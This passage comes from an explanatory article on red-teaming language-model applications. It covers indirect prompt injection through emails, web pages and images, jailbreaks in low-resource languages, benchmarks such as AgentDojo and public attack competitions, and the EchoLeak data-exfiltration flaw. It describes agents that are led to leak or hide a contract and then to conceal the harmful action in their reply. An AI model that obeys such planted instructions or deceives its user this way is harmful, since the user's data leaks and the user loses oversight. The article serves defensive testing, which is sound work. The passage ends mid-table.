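# Red-teaming language models with indirect, multilingual and multimodal attacks: practice and limits

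## What a red team tests in a language-model application

Red teaming is the practice of testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail, under agreed rules, so that its owners can fix the failures. Armies and computer-security teams used it long before it was applied to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In the simplest test of a language model, a person types in English and tries to get an answer the model should not give. Much testing still looks like that, and Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) note in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* that most datasets of test prompts are in English. But products built on language models now read documents and web pages, take requests in many languages, accept pictures and speech, and act through other software. An English chat test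 covers almost none of this.

A red team needs to test the application, which is the language model together with its instructions, tools, data sources, filters and permissions. If the model takes actions through tools, such as sending email or editing files, the application is an agent.

### An email assistant

A red team might test an assistant that a company gives its staff for handling email. The assistant searches the mailbox, summarises messages, opens attachments and links, and sends replies. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) uses a very similar test target. In that test, the developer's instructions tell the assistant to judge whether sending a message is appropriate, based on the user's wishes, trusted policies and the ordinary norms of correspondence. If it is, the assistant should send the message at once, without showing a draft or asking, which is convenient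 but means that nobody checks the message before it goes out.

Suppose the developer has also forbidden the assistant to share project details outside the company, a rule that comes from an example in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026). One morning a user asks for a summary of the unread mail. The following can then reach the model:

| What enters the model | In the email assistant | Who can write it |
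|---|---|---|
| Developer instructions | The rule about project details | The developer |
| The user's request | "Summarise my unread mail" | The user |
| Retrieved text | Older messages and shared files that a search brings up | Colleagues, customers, strangers |
| Tool results | The body of a new email, a linked web page | Anyone who can send mail or publish a page |
| Images | A screenshot or scanned invoice in an attachment | Usually the sender |
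| Speech | A dictated request, or a voice message in the inbox | The user in one case, the caller in the other |

An entry point is a place where attacker-controlled content can reach the model, and the lower four rows contain many of them. An attacker needs no password for any of these. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an attacker only needs to be able to place content somewhere the agent will look.

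### One context, several authors

The software around the model joins all this material into one sequence, called the context, which the model uses as its input. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, described how developers built products on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, by adding the user's text to the end of a fixed instruction, such as a request to translate the text below. If the user's text also contained an instruction, the model might follow that instead of translating it. Willison compared this to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for data. Sending the command and the data to the database separately is a good remedy for SQL injection. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but by April 2023 thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their architecture at the time.

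A language model does not inherently distinguish between data and instructions, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far.

Developers instead have a ranking of sources, usually called the instruction hierarchy. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* writes the context as a list C = [(m₀, ℓ₀), …, (mₙ, ℓₙ)], in which each m is a message and each ℓ its privilege level. The developer's instructions (the "system prompt") rank above the user, the user above the earlier conversation, and the conversation above tool results. OpenAI's version is called the Chain of Command. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), every instruction has an authority level, and the model should follow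 the higher one when instructions conflict. An early version of the Model Spec, which thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, classed quoted text, attachments, tool outputs and "multimodal data" (such as images and sound) as untrusted by default, and told the model to treat any instructions in them as information. Read literally, this rule would cover a request the user dictates, so the developer of a voice product has to make clear which audio is the user's.

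A ranking is not enough, because the same message can be data in one setting and an instruction in another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* splits each message into an instruction component and a data component, depending on the rest of the context. Suppose an email contains a request for the latest project figures. If the user asked for a summary, the assistant only has to report the request. If the user told the assistant to answer whatever needs answering, the request also affects what the assistant should do next, and it conflicts with the developer's ban. A filter that looked only at the email could not distinguish these two cases.

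Models also do not keep track of the sources very well. Willison has summarised research on "role confusion", in which a model identifies who is speaking partly by how the text looks. When the researchers reworded attack text to look less like the format the model associates with a given role, average attack success in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%, even though the meaning stayed the same to a human reader. A red team that probes the hierarchy is testing trained behaviour that nothing in the model enforces.

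### Who attacks whom

A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to make a model produce what its rules forbid. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content the application reads while working for a user, so the user is the victim rather than the attacker, and most likely doesn't know it. People often confuse the two terms, as Willison (2024) complained. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes them by which levels in the ranking of instructions conflict. In a jailbreak, user text conflicts with the system's safety rules, while in an injection, a tool's output conflicts with the user's instructions.

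Some attacks are near the border between jailbreaks and prompt injection. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper about a model the company trained to attack its other models, uses "direct prompt injection" for a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions. For most testing purposes this belongs with jailbreaks, because the user is the attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes a more unusual case, in which an attacker tricks people into pasting hostile text into a chatbot, so the user enters the attack but is still its victim.

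This distinction changes what counts as a good result. If a user asks for help making a bomb, a refusal is enough, because the request leaves no other task to complete. A model can do well against such requests by refusing them. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) tested four types of model. The hardest to break at every size was one that drafted sixteen answers and offered only the two that a second model ranked least harmful. They add that it tended to be harmless by being evasive.

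Evasiveness would be a fault in the email assistant. If a user asks for a summary of twenty messages and one contains an instruction to forward a contract to an outside address, the assistant should summarize the messages accurately without forwarding the contract. If it gave up whenever it met hostile text, any stranger with the user's address could disable it, and Greshake and colleagues list denial of service among attackers' possible goals. Wallace and colleagues therefore reward the defending model in training for both resisting the attack and completing its original task. Testers should also record both, because an assistant that does nothing will pass any test that counts only successful attacks.

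### How the practice developed

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trace red teaming to military war-gaming, in which a team thought like the enemy to expose weaknesses in a plan. Cybersecurity practitioners adopted the idea, using red teams to simulate break-ins. Two papers from 2022 then applied it to language models on a large scale.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, automated red-teaming in three steps. One model wrote questions, the target chatbot answered them, and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) picked out the offensive replies. Half a million questions, written without any examples to copy, drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. Training the question-writing model with rewards for drawing offensive replies raised the rate above 40% in one setting, but its questions became repetitive, and 78% of them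 contained the word "invisible".

Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, had 324 crowdworkers in the US hold open-ended conversations with an assistant, try to "make the AI behave badly", and rate their own success from 0 to 4. The crowdworkers produced 38,961 attacks. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other three types showed no such trend. Both papers tested a model in conversation, without a mailbox that a third party could write to or a tool that the model could misuse.

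Prompt injection came to red teaming from people who were building products. Willison proposed the name in September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside had posted examples of the translation trick. That November, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022; a different Perez) studied two forms of it on GPT-3. In goal hijacking, the attacker's text replaces the task, and in prompt leaking, the model reveals the developer's instructions. Simple inputs written by hand were enough for both.

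These attacks still came from the person using the model. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues instead planted instructions in material that an application would fetch for somebody else. They showed that this worked on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, where text hidden from the user on a web page could steer the assistant reading the page. They also discussed email clients that might read a hostile message and forward it to others, like a computer worm, and they built an example with the instructions inside an image.

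### The model and the application around it

A test of the model alone shows what it writes in reply to a given text. The owner of an email assistant wants to know what can happen to the mailbox, which also depends on the rest of the application. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* uses a scheme from security engineering in which an attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). In the email assistant, an incoming message is a source and the send function is a sink. Without the send function, the model would be just as vulnerable to injected instructions and could still give the user a false summary, but it could not send out a contract from the mailbox.

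Results from testing a model therefore do not carry over to the application, or vice versa. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that parts which are safe individually can be unsafe together, and that a secure system can contain insecure parts if it has the right controls. David C recommends one such control, which is to limit the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more access to sensitive tools than the stranger has. A red team can test whether the application enforces this limit, mostly through ordinary software testing.

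Some weaknesses appear only at the application level. Greshake and colleagues observed that some systems did not apply their input filters to retrieved text, so a prompt that the filter might have blocked in the chat box could enter through a web page. The *Systematic Survey* describes a vulnerability in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which hostile text in project files caused the agent to run arbitrary commands during routine work. The underlying model could not have run commands in a chat test.

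Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming should become a branch of security red teaming. They acknowledge an opposing view, that AI differs enough from other software that the old procedures would impose the wrong structure on it. Their position looks largely right for the email assistant, since an attacker will take the easiest route, whether or not it runs through the model. It is less persuasive for harms that don't require a break-in, such as bad advice to a distressed user, and they suggest bringing in psychologists for those.

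### The stages of an exercise

AI red-teaming exercises have been weakest at planning, judging by a literature review that Sinha and colleagues cite. All 99 papers in the review reported an attack on an AI component, but none reported a pre-engagement stage, when a security team and its client agree on what they will do.

For the email assistant, that agreement would specify which version to test, which accounts and tools are off limits, and who receives the findings and when. Security teams call these terms the rules of engagement. They also give the testers legal protection for attacking the mail system.

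The red team then defines a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Wallace and colleagues let their attacker change a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, but not privileged files such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. The attacker typically sees the user's latest message and the content it will alter, and may query the target a limited number of times. The equivalent here might be a stranger who can send one email and knows roughly how the product works, but cannot rewrite the developer's instructions or alter the send function.

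The attackers next need instructions, which can be as open as those Ganguli and colleagues gave or as narrow as "get the contract sent to this outside address". People, programs or other models then produce the attacks, and someone has to discard the invalid ones. An attack that works only by changing something no outsider could reach is of little use to the owner. Wallace and colleagues filter out invalid attacks with automatic checks, such as whether an attack fits the format of the tool response it replaces.

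A grader, which may be a person, a program or a model, decides whether each attack succeeded. Here it would look for the contract in the outbox and then check the summary. The red team's report should let the owner reproduce each failure and see how much damage it could do. According to Sinha and colleagues, the red team is responsible for demonstrating the weakness and arguing fairly for its seriousness, and the owner for working with the team on a remedy. Repair is harder than in most software, where a small code change often fixes a vulnerability. Many model weaknesses have no known fix, so the owner may have to remove a permission or add another layer of defence. The red team then tests again with both old and new attacks.

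Red teams usually report their main result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks or scenarios in which the attacker's goal was achieved. The rate depends heavily on which unit is counted. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the most common version is the percentage of prompts in a test set that contributed to a harmful response. Wallace and colleagues count the percentage of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. If a red team makes ten attempts at each of 100 scenarios and gets 50 successes, all in different scenarios, the ASR is 5% per attempt and 50% per scenario. A per-scenario rate means little without the attempt budget, which is the number of tries an attacker is allowed on each scenario (ten in this example).

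Whether the attacker learns between tries also matters. A static attack is written in advance and used unchanged, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the target's behaviour or defences. Wallace and colleagues gave the same attacking model an equal number of queries, either as independent tries or in a sequence where it could see the target's reactions. The sequence achieved the higher ASR, and its lead grew with the number of queries. A stranger emailing the assistant may see no reaction, unless the product is on public sale and the stranger can practise on another copy. The red team has to state in its threat model which of these attackers the test represents.

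## Testing for hostile instructions in documents, web pages and tool results

A test for indirect prompt injection needs a user with an ordinary request and a third party who has left an instruction where the application will read it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way of building such tests that other researchers were still using in 2026. It includes four simulated workplaces. One of them, Workspace, has email, a calendar and shared files, much like the email assistant's environment.

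### Building one test

The tester begins with a harmless request, the user task. For the email assistant this could be "Summarise my unread mail", with twenty unread messages in the mailbox. A few of them contain facts that any good summary must mention, such as a meeting that has moved to Thursday, so that a program can check the answer. In AgentDojo this program is the task's utility function, which uses the model's answer and the state of the mailbox before and after to return yes or no.

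Each user task also comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it. Debenedetti and colleagues use this list to place attacks where the agent will find them. If a hostile message sat in a folder the agent never opened, it would get credit for resisting an attack that never reached it.

The attacker's goal, or injection task, is to get a contract sent to an outside address. Goals in AgentDojo take between one and twenty steps, and range from sending a generic email to passing on a login code. The goal has to be something the assistant can do. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes, AgentDojo checks this with a control run that gives the model the attacker's goal as if it were the user's own request. If the assistant can't find the contract even when its user asks for it, its failure to leak the contract is poor evidence of security. For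 the email assistant's control run, the tester would have to lift the ban on sharing project details, because the ban itself might stop the message.

The attack enters through the body of one unread email from a stranger. The tester writes an otherwise normal message and inserts a different attack text at the same point on each run.

The mailbox, shared files and send function are simulated, so any message the assistant sends goes only to a simulated outbox. Debenedetti and colleagues filled their simulated workplaces with invented data, partly with the help of language models, whose output they checked by hand. They wrote the tools as ordinary code. An earlier benchmark, ToolEmu, used a language model to generate the tools' responses. This takes less work, but an injection might fool the model that simulates the tools as well as the one under test.

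A language model acting as grader could fall for the injection too. AgentDojo therefore uses a second program, the security function, to decide whether the attacker succeeded. Here it would look for the contract in the outbox. Since the two checks are separate, a run can end in four ways:

| | Summary correct | Summary wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Contract not sent** | The assistant resisted the attack and did its job | The attack disrupted the work, or the assistant gave up |
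| **Contract sent** | The attack worked, and the user may see nothing odd | The attack worked, but the user may notice that something is wrong |

Debenedetti and colleagues report three rates. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the model completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of cases in which the model completes the user's task without harmful side effects, as in the top left cell. The targeted attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal, whether or not the model completes the summary.

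A case is one user task paired with one attacker goal from the same workplace. Workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 goals, which makes 240 cases. The first version of AgentDojo had 629 cases, and by June 2026 there were more than 900. Many cases overlap, because the original 629 reuse the same 97 user tasks and 27 goals. A mistake in one Workspace goal would affect 40 cases.

### How the set-up can distort the result

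The models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024 are long out of date, but the results still show how much an attack success rate (ASR) depends on the tester's choices.

One such choice is how much of the text the attacker controls. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of cases in the workplace modelled on Slack, a messaging service, where the agent also reads web pages. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest the rate was this high because the attacker controlled much of what the tools returned there. Injections also worked best near the end of a tool's response, with an average success rate of up to 70%. A stranger who writes to the email assistant controls one message out of twenty and cannot choose where it appears in the list. If the tester always put the hostile email last, or let the attacker write half the inbox, the ASR would overstate how often the attacker the owner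 is worried about would succeed.

Some tests skip part of the agent's work. InjecAgent, another benchmark from 2024, tests what the model does after it receives a single hostile tool result. In a real mailbox, the assistant must first choose which messages to open, and it must also finish the summary.

What the attacker knows about the model and the user can raise or lower an attack's success rate. Debenedetti and colleagues tested an attack that addressed both by name, and then varied the names. The attack succeeded in 45.8% of cases with neutral wording such as "the user" and in 47.7% with both correct names, so giving the attacker this information did little to inflate the result. A wrong name for the user cut the rate to 23.2%, and a wrong name for the model cut it to 23.7%. Reusing old attacks can therefore distort results more. If a tester runs a collection written for one model against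 another without changing the names, the second model may look about twice as safe as it is.

Knowing the application's internal details probably helps an attacker more than knowing names. An attacker who knows exactly what the send function is called, or the internal number of the message containing the contract, can write a far more specific instruction than a stranger could. The tester should give the attacker these details only if the product's documentation or a trial account would reveal them.

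The user's task also affects the result. An agent can write a summary with read access alone, but to answer any messages that need a reply, it must have the send function, which the attacker also needs. In 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack. A test suite containing only summary tasks will overstate the security of any design that withholds the send function until a task requires it.

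A low ASR can also result from a weak model. In the 2024 study, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found this unsurprising, since weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even after accepting the instruction. Measuring benign utility helps to identify such cases, because an assistant that completes few tasks for its user will probably complete few for an attacker.

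The entry point may also affect which model looks best. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models from six providers in AgentDojo's four workplaces, using two different entry points to see whether comparisons between the models change. An owner choosing a model for the email assistant would want a comparison made with hostile emails, and might be misled by one made with hostile tool descriptions.

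### The first public competition

AgentDojo's first attacks used fixed templates, which could address a model by name but did not adapt to its behavior. Attacks by people who can watch the target respond and try again are harder to defend against. Gray Swan AI, which sells red-teaming tools, has run two large competitions in which members of the public attacked simulated agents for prizes.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition, which ran for a month from 8 March 2025 and offered $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly in every scenario. An automated grader judged the attempts first, and human experts handled appeals.

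The competition included both direct and indirect attacks. In a direct attack, or jailbreak, the participant chatted with the agent as its user, for example trying to make a shopping assistant buy a gun for a user it knew was 14. In an indirect attack, the participant planted instructions in data that the agent read, such as a log file. Indirect attacks had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 27.1%, against 5.7% for direct ones. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, such as unauthorised use of a tool, at 36.8% against 4.2%.

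These percentages are shares of user sessions. About 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts would be 3.4% per attempt, far below the 12.7% that Zou and colleagues give for both kinds of attack together. The comparison between direct and indirect attacks was also uncontrolled, because participants chose what to attack and how, and may have planted instructions mostly where this looked promising. Still, a fivefold difference is hard to explain by that alone.

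### An attack the user does not notice

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results of the second competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which dropped the direct attacks. Gray Swan developed the competition with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Over three weeks, 464 participants competing for $40,000 made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models.

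The 41 scenarios covered three settings. In 18, the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping, healthcare or running a smart home. In 15, it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, so hostile text could reach the model as part of an image. Four scenarios served as a pilot, and the main results cover the other 37.

One scenario closely resembles the email assistant. A user asks for urgent messages, and the mailbox includes a marketing email that the attacker wrote. The attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a plausible summary and misses the deadline. Dziemian and colleagues made all the harmful actions resemble the agent's current work. A test in which a mail agent was suddenly told to transfer money would be easier to pass.

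They also required the agent to give a final reply that did not reveal the harmful action it had carried out, a requirement that earlier tests of this kind had mostly lacked. People who use agents tend to read only this reply. The full record of tool calls, even when available, is usually too long and complicated to check. For most scenarios, a program checked for the harmful action and a language model graded the reply. In some of these, the reply also had to mislead the user about what had happened. Seven scenarios used only the program, so they did not require concealment.

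This makes the reported ASRs lower than they would be if the test counted every harmful action. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also passed in about 53% of those, which gives its reported ASR of 8.5% per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 0.5%, but only 23.7% of its harmful actions came with a passing reply, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The rate of harmful actions is more relevant to an owner who wants to know how often the contract would leave the company, because it has left even when the reply reveals the attack, though such a reply may let the user limit the damage.

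These two models had the highest and lowest ASRs. Two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had ASRs of 1.0% and 1.3%, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 4.8%. Across all models, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judgement, and the same successes make up 12.8% of submissions. Opus 4.5 has a much higher failure rate when measured by scenario. At least one attack succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

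Attacks succeeded most often in tool use, at 4.8% of attempts, followed by computer use at 3.1% and coding at 2.5%. Dziemian and colleagues think the coding rate may be lower because they built those scenarios from records of real coding sessions, which look more like the models' safety training data. Many of the tool scenarios instead used tool output made up by a language model. The order also varied by model. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both more vulnerable in computer use than in tool use, and Gemini's ASR for computer use was 16.2%, nearly double its rate for tools.

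More capable models were not clearly safer. The correlation between ASR and scores on a hard science test was weak and could easily have arisen by chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar test scores, but one had nearly twice the ASR of the other. Within the Claude family, the stronger models did better. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than general ability.

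Several conditions favoured the attackers. They saw the whole conversation before the attack, knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, and could watch the results. At the organisers' request, companies turned off their models' usual filters. Most models also ran without the reasoning step, often called thinking, that they can take before answering. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, in which the agent has a single turn. This seems too strong as a general claim, since a real attacker may have more than three weeks and may send a second email after seeing how the assistant answered the first.

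Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of a plateau. The paper also argues that a 0.5% success rate is high for an agent that reads thousands of outside texts a day. But that rate comes from deliberate attacks by people trying to win money, and most incoming mail is not an attack, so the rate can't be applied to everything an agent reads.

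### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attacker who may not be able to practise on the model inside the email assistant can practise on a different one. To see how much this would help, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks unchanged against all 13 models and two others. The success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba. It was 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, and 45% on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

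Attacks transferred better from stronger models to weaker ones than the reverse. The 44 attacks in the collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues had seen the same pattern a year earlier. This is probably because simple tricks are enough to beat weak models, while an attack that beats the strongest one uses a weakness that nearly all of them share.

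The scenarios may explain some of this, because the attacks on Opus 4.5 came from the minority in which it failed, and any model may fail easily in those. Forty-four attacks is also a small sample. Opus 4.5's own score of 2.5% calls for similar caution, because most of the collection came from attacks on weaker models, including 344 on Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Attacks did not always work when repeated, even on the model they had originally succeeded against.

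One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Each attack presented the situation to the model as a simulation with its own controls. This gives red teams a reason to try known attacks from elsewhere before inventing new ones, and not to count the 63 successes as separate weaknesses.

Anyone could use published attacks, so Gray Swan released only 95 of them, which had worked against Qwen3 VL but not against any of the closed models. Government institutes received the full set. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open models, and could use these attacks in training.

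### The benchmark made from the competition

Gray Swan and its partners have since built a second set of tests, usually called the IPI benchmark, with 28 new scenarios. The scenarios cover coding, computer use and tool use, and involve harms that are difficult to undo, such as leaking private data or destroying files. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, the benchmark's 1,130 attacks each worked on several models. Anthropic had previously used a benchmark that Zou and colleagues made from the first competition, and its models had been at or near the best possible score on it for several releases. Anthropic then dropped that benchmark and adopted the IPI benchmark.

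The results give the probability that an attacker finds a working attack within a set attempt budget. With 15 attempts they were as follows:

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
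| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

On a single attempt, the attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, 0.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may include safeguards, so this difference would, if anything, favour the competitors. But Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and AI companies received attacks from the earlier competition to use in training, so some of the improvement may be specific to attacks in this style.

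Newer models have done at least as well. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on the IPI benchmark, which puts it ahead of Opus 5. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reported. The same model refused harmful requests from its users less often than any other in the comparison, so resistance to injection and resistance to misuse do not necessarily improve together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has since followed in September and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) in November, so the July table is best read as a comparison of that summer's models.

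A benchmark with 28 scenarios can show that one model is much weaker than another on the same tests. The gap between 2.0% and 43.9% is too large to come from one or two unusual scenarios. Smaller gaps are less certain. If every scenario counts equally, an attacker who succeeds a little over half the time in one scenario and never in the others would score 2.0% overall. The difference between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 amounts to about one scenario.

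If every attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had the same independent 3.1% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts about 38% of the time. The reported figure is 20.0%, which suggests that the successes cluster in scenarios that are easy to break, while other scenarios are very hard. The average therefore matters less to the owner of the email assistant than whether the assistant resembles one of the easy scenarios.

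A different set of scenarios can reverse the ranking. Anthropic also tested its models on 129 browser tasks, using attacks by professional red-teamers with ten attempts on each. Sonnet 5, the weakest Claude model in the table above, did best, with an ASR of 0.93% per attempt. Opus 5 had an ASR of 3.7%. Mythos 5, second in the table, had 29.7%, and at least one attack on it succeeded in 71 of the 129 tasks. These results are for the models with thinking and without the product's safeguards. With the strongest safeguards on, no attack on any of the three succeeded. A company that chose Mythos 5 for a browsing agent because of its IPI score, and left the safeguards off, would have had a more vulnerable agent than it expected.

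### A flaw in a deployed product

Shared benchmarks also leave out the particular software around a product's model. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much can depend on that software. Copilot is an assistant that works with a company's mail and documents. Security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed the flaw in 2025.

*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes an attack that started with a harmless-looking email containing instructions for the assistant. Microsoft's classifier for detecting such instructions let the email through. The instructions made the assistant put private information into the address of a link in its reply, in a form that another safeguard missed. This alone would have required the user to click the link, but the last step made the user's software fetch the address automatically, through a Microsoft service that the security rules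 trusted. The information was sent with that request.

*The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026) classifies this as a scope violation, in which an attacker exploits an assistant's access to many sources. The competition scenarios simulate this part of the attack quite well, with a hostile email, private data that the assistant can access and an unsuspecting user. The later steps depended on how one product displayed its replies.

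The test built at the start of this section would have missed EchoLeak because its security function checks the outbox for the contract, and in this attack the assistant sends no email. The simulated mailbox also has no display where a reply could load outside content. To catch such a leak, the red team would have to run the assistant with its real display software and monitor every connection it makes. They could put an invented reference number in the contract and search the outgoing traffic for it, but this would miss a copy that the assistant had encoded or reworded.

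## Testing in languages other than English

The email assistant will have to process messages in whatever languages its users and their correspondents write in. Tests for hostile instructions often don't cover this range of languages. *INFUSE*, an indirect prompt injection benchmark from October 2026, has all its tasks, attacks and grading instructions in English. Research on other languages has mostly concerned jailbreaks. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful prompts into low-resource languages, which have little text for training and testing models. According to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), these attacks had a 79% success rate against GPT-4, compared with under 15% for high-resource languages.

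### Why English safety training may not carry over

Language models learn many languages in pretraining, from a huge collection of text, and learn to refuse harmful requests later, from a much smaller set of examples. Those examples are mostly in English, as Mustafa and Wu (2026) note in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, a review of 37 benchmarks. A model can therefore know enough Swahili to write a threatening letter but have little training in refusing such requests in Swahili.

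*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) compared refusal rates for harmful requests in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The average rate across three small open models fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages (more than 1% of the archive) to 43.9% in low-resource ones (less than 0.1%), such as Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba. The drop varied by model. In low-resource languages, Gemma 2 9B still refused 70.3% of the requests, but Qwen2.5 7B refused only 28.8%.

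Filters around the model can be even more uneven across languages than the model itself. Mustafa and Wu report F1 scores for filters on RabakBench, a benchmark built for Singapore. F1 is high only if a filter catches most harmful text and raises few false alarms. The filter WildGuard scored 78.89% on Singlish, the local English-based vernacular, and 2.32% on Tamil. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 66.50% on Singlish and 0.06% on Chinese. A developer can translate everything into English and filter the translation, which often works fairly well because English filters are better. But Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) warn in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* that translation errors carry over into the filter's decision, especially with dialect and mixed languages.

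A third possible cause is that the model understands a harmful request but does not connect it with refusing. Researchers look for this in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They average the activations for harmful English prompts, subtract the average for safe English prompts, and call the difference *e*. The same calculation in another language gives a second difference, *t*. If harm looks the same to the model in both languages, *t* should point the same way as *e*. One measure of this is

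retained component = 100 × (*t* · *e*) / (*e* · *e*),

where the dot stands for the dot product. A value of 100% means that the full English signal is present, and a value near zero means that almost none of it is.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the English signal models retained in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions, then rewrote each one to suit local life and speech. In 11 of 12 model-language pairs, both versions retained less than 10% of the English signal, and in several the value was negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. The models' average probability of producing a standard refusal was 1.05% for the literal prompts and 1.15% for the localised ones, so localisation made almost no difference overall.

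Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode the harmful concepts, but that this information doesn't reach whatever produces refusals. In one of their examples, Mistral complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili, so it had evidently understood the request. The measurements alone don't establish their conclusion, because the signal would also be weak if a model had not recognised that a request was harmful. Literal and localised prompts produced very similar activations, but that could also happen if a model understood neither version. Native speakers found a lot of repetition, garbled script and switching between languages in the replies. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

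Aziz and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they intervened in the models. They took a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and found that it still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource ones, even where the model rarely refused. The signal was weaker in those languages, and strengthening it artificially often restored refusals, though some prompts still got through. This suggests that the signal is often present but too weak to trigger a refusal, whereas Oppong and colleagues found hardly any signal. Both teams tested two of the same languages, Amharic and Swahili, but used different prompts, reference languages and model layers. An earlier study of 14 languages, which *Minionese* (2026) summarises, found that refusal directions taken from English worked almost perfectly in the others. The mechanism is therefore still in dispute, but red teams can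 already conclude that a model's fluency in a language is poor evidence of its safety in that language.

### Building the test set

A red team can produce non-English prompts in several ways, and most large test sets combine them.

| Method | What it can catch | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
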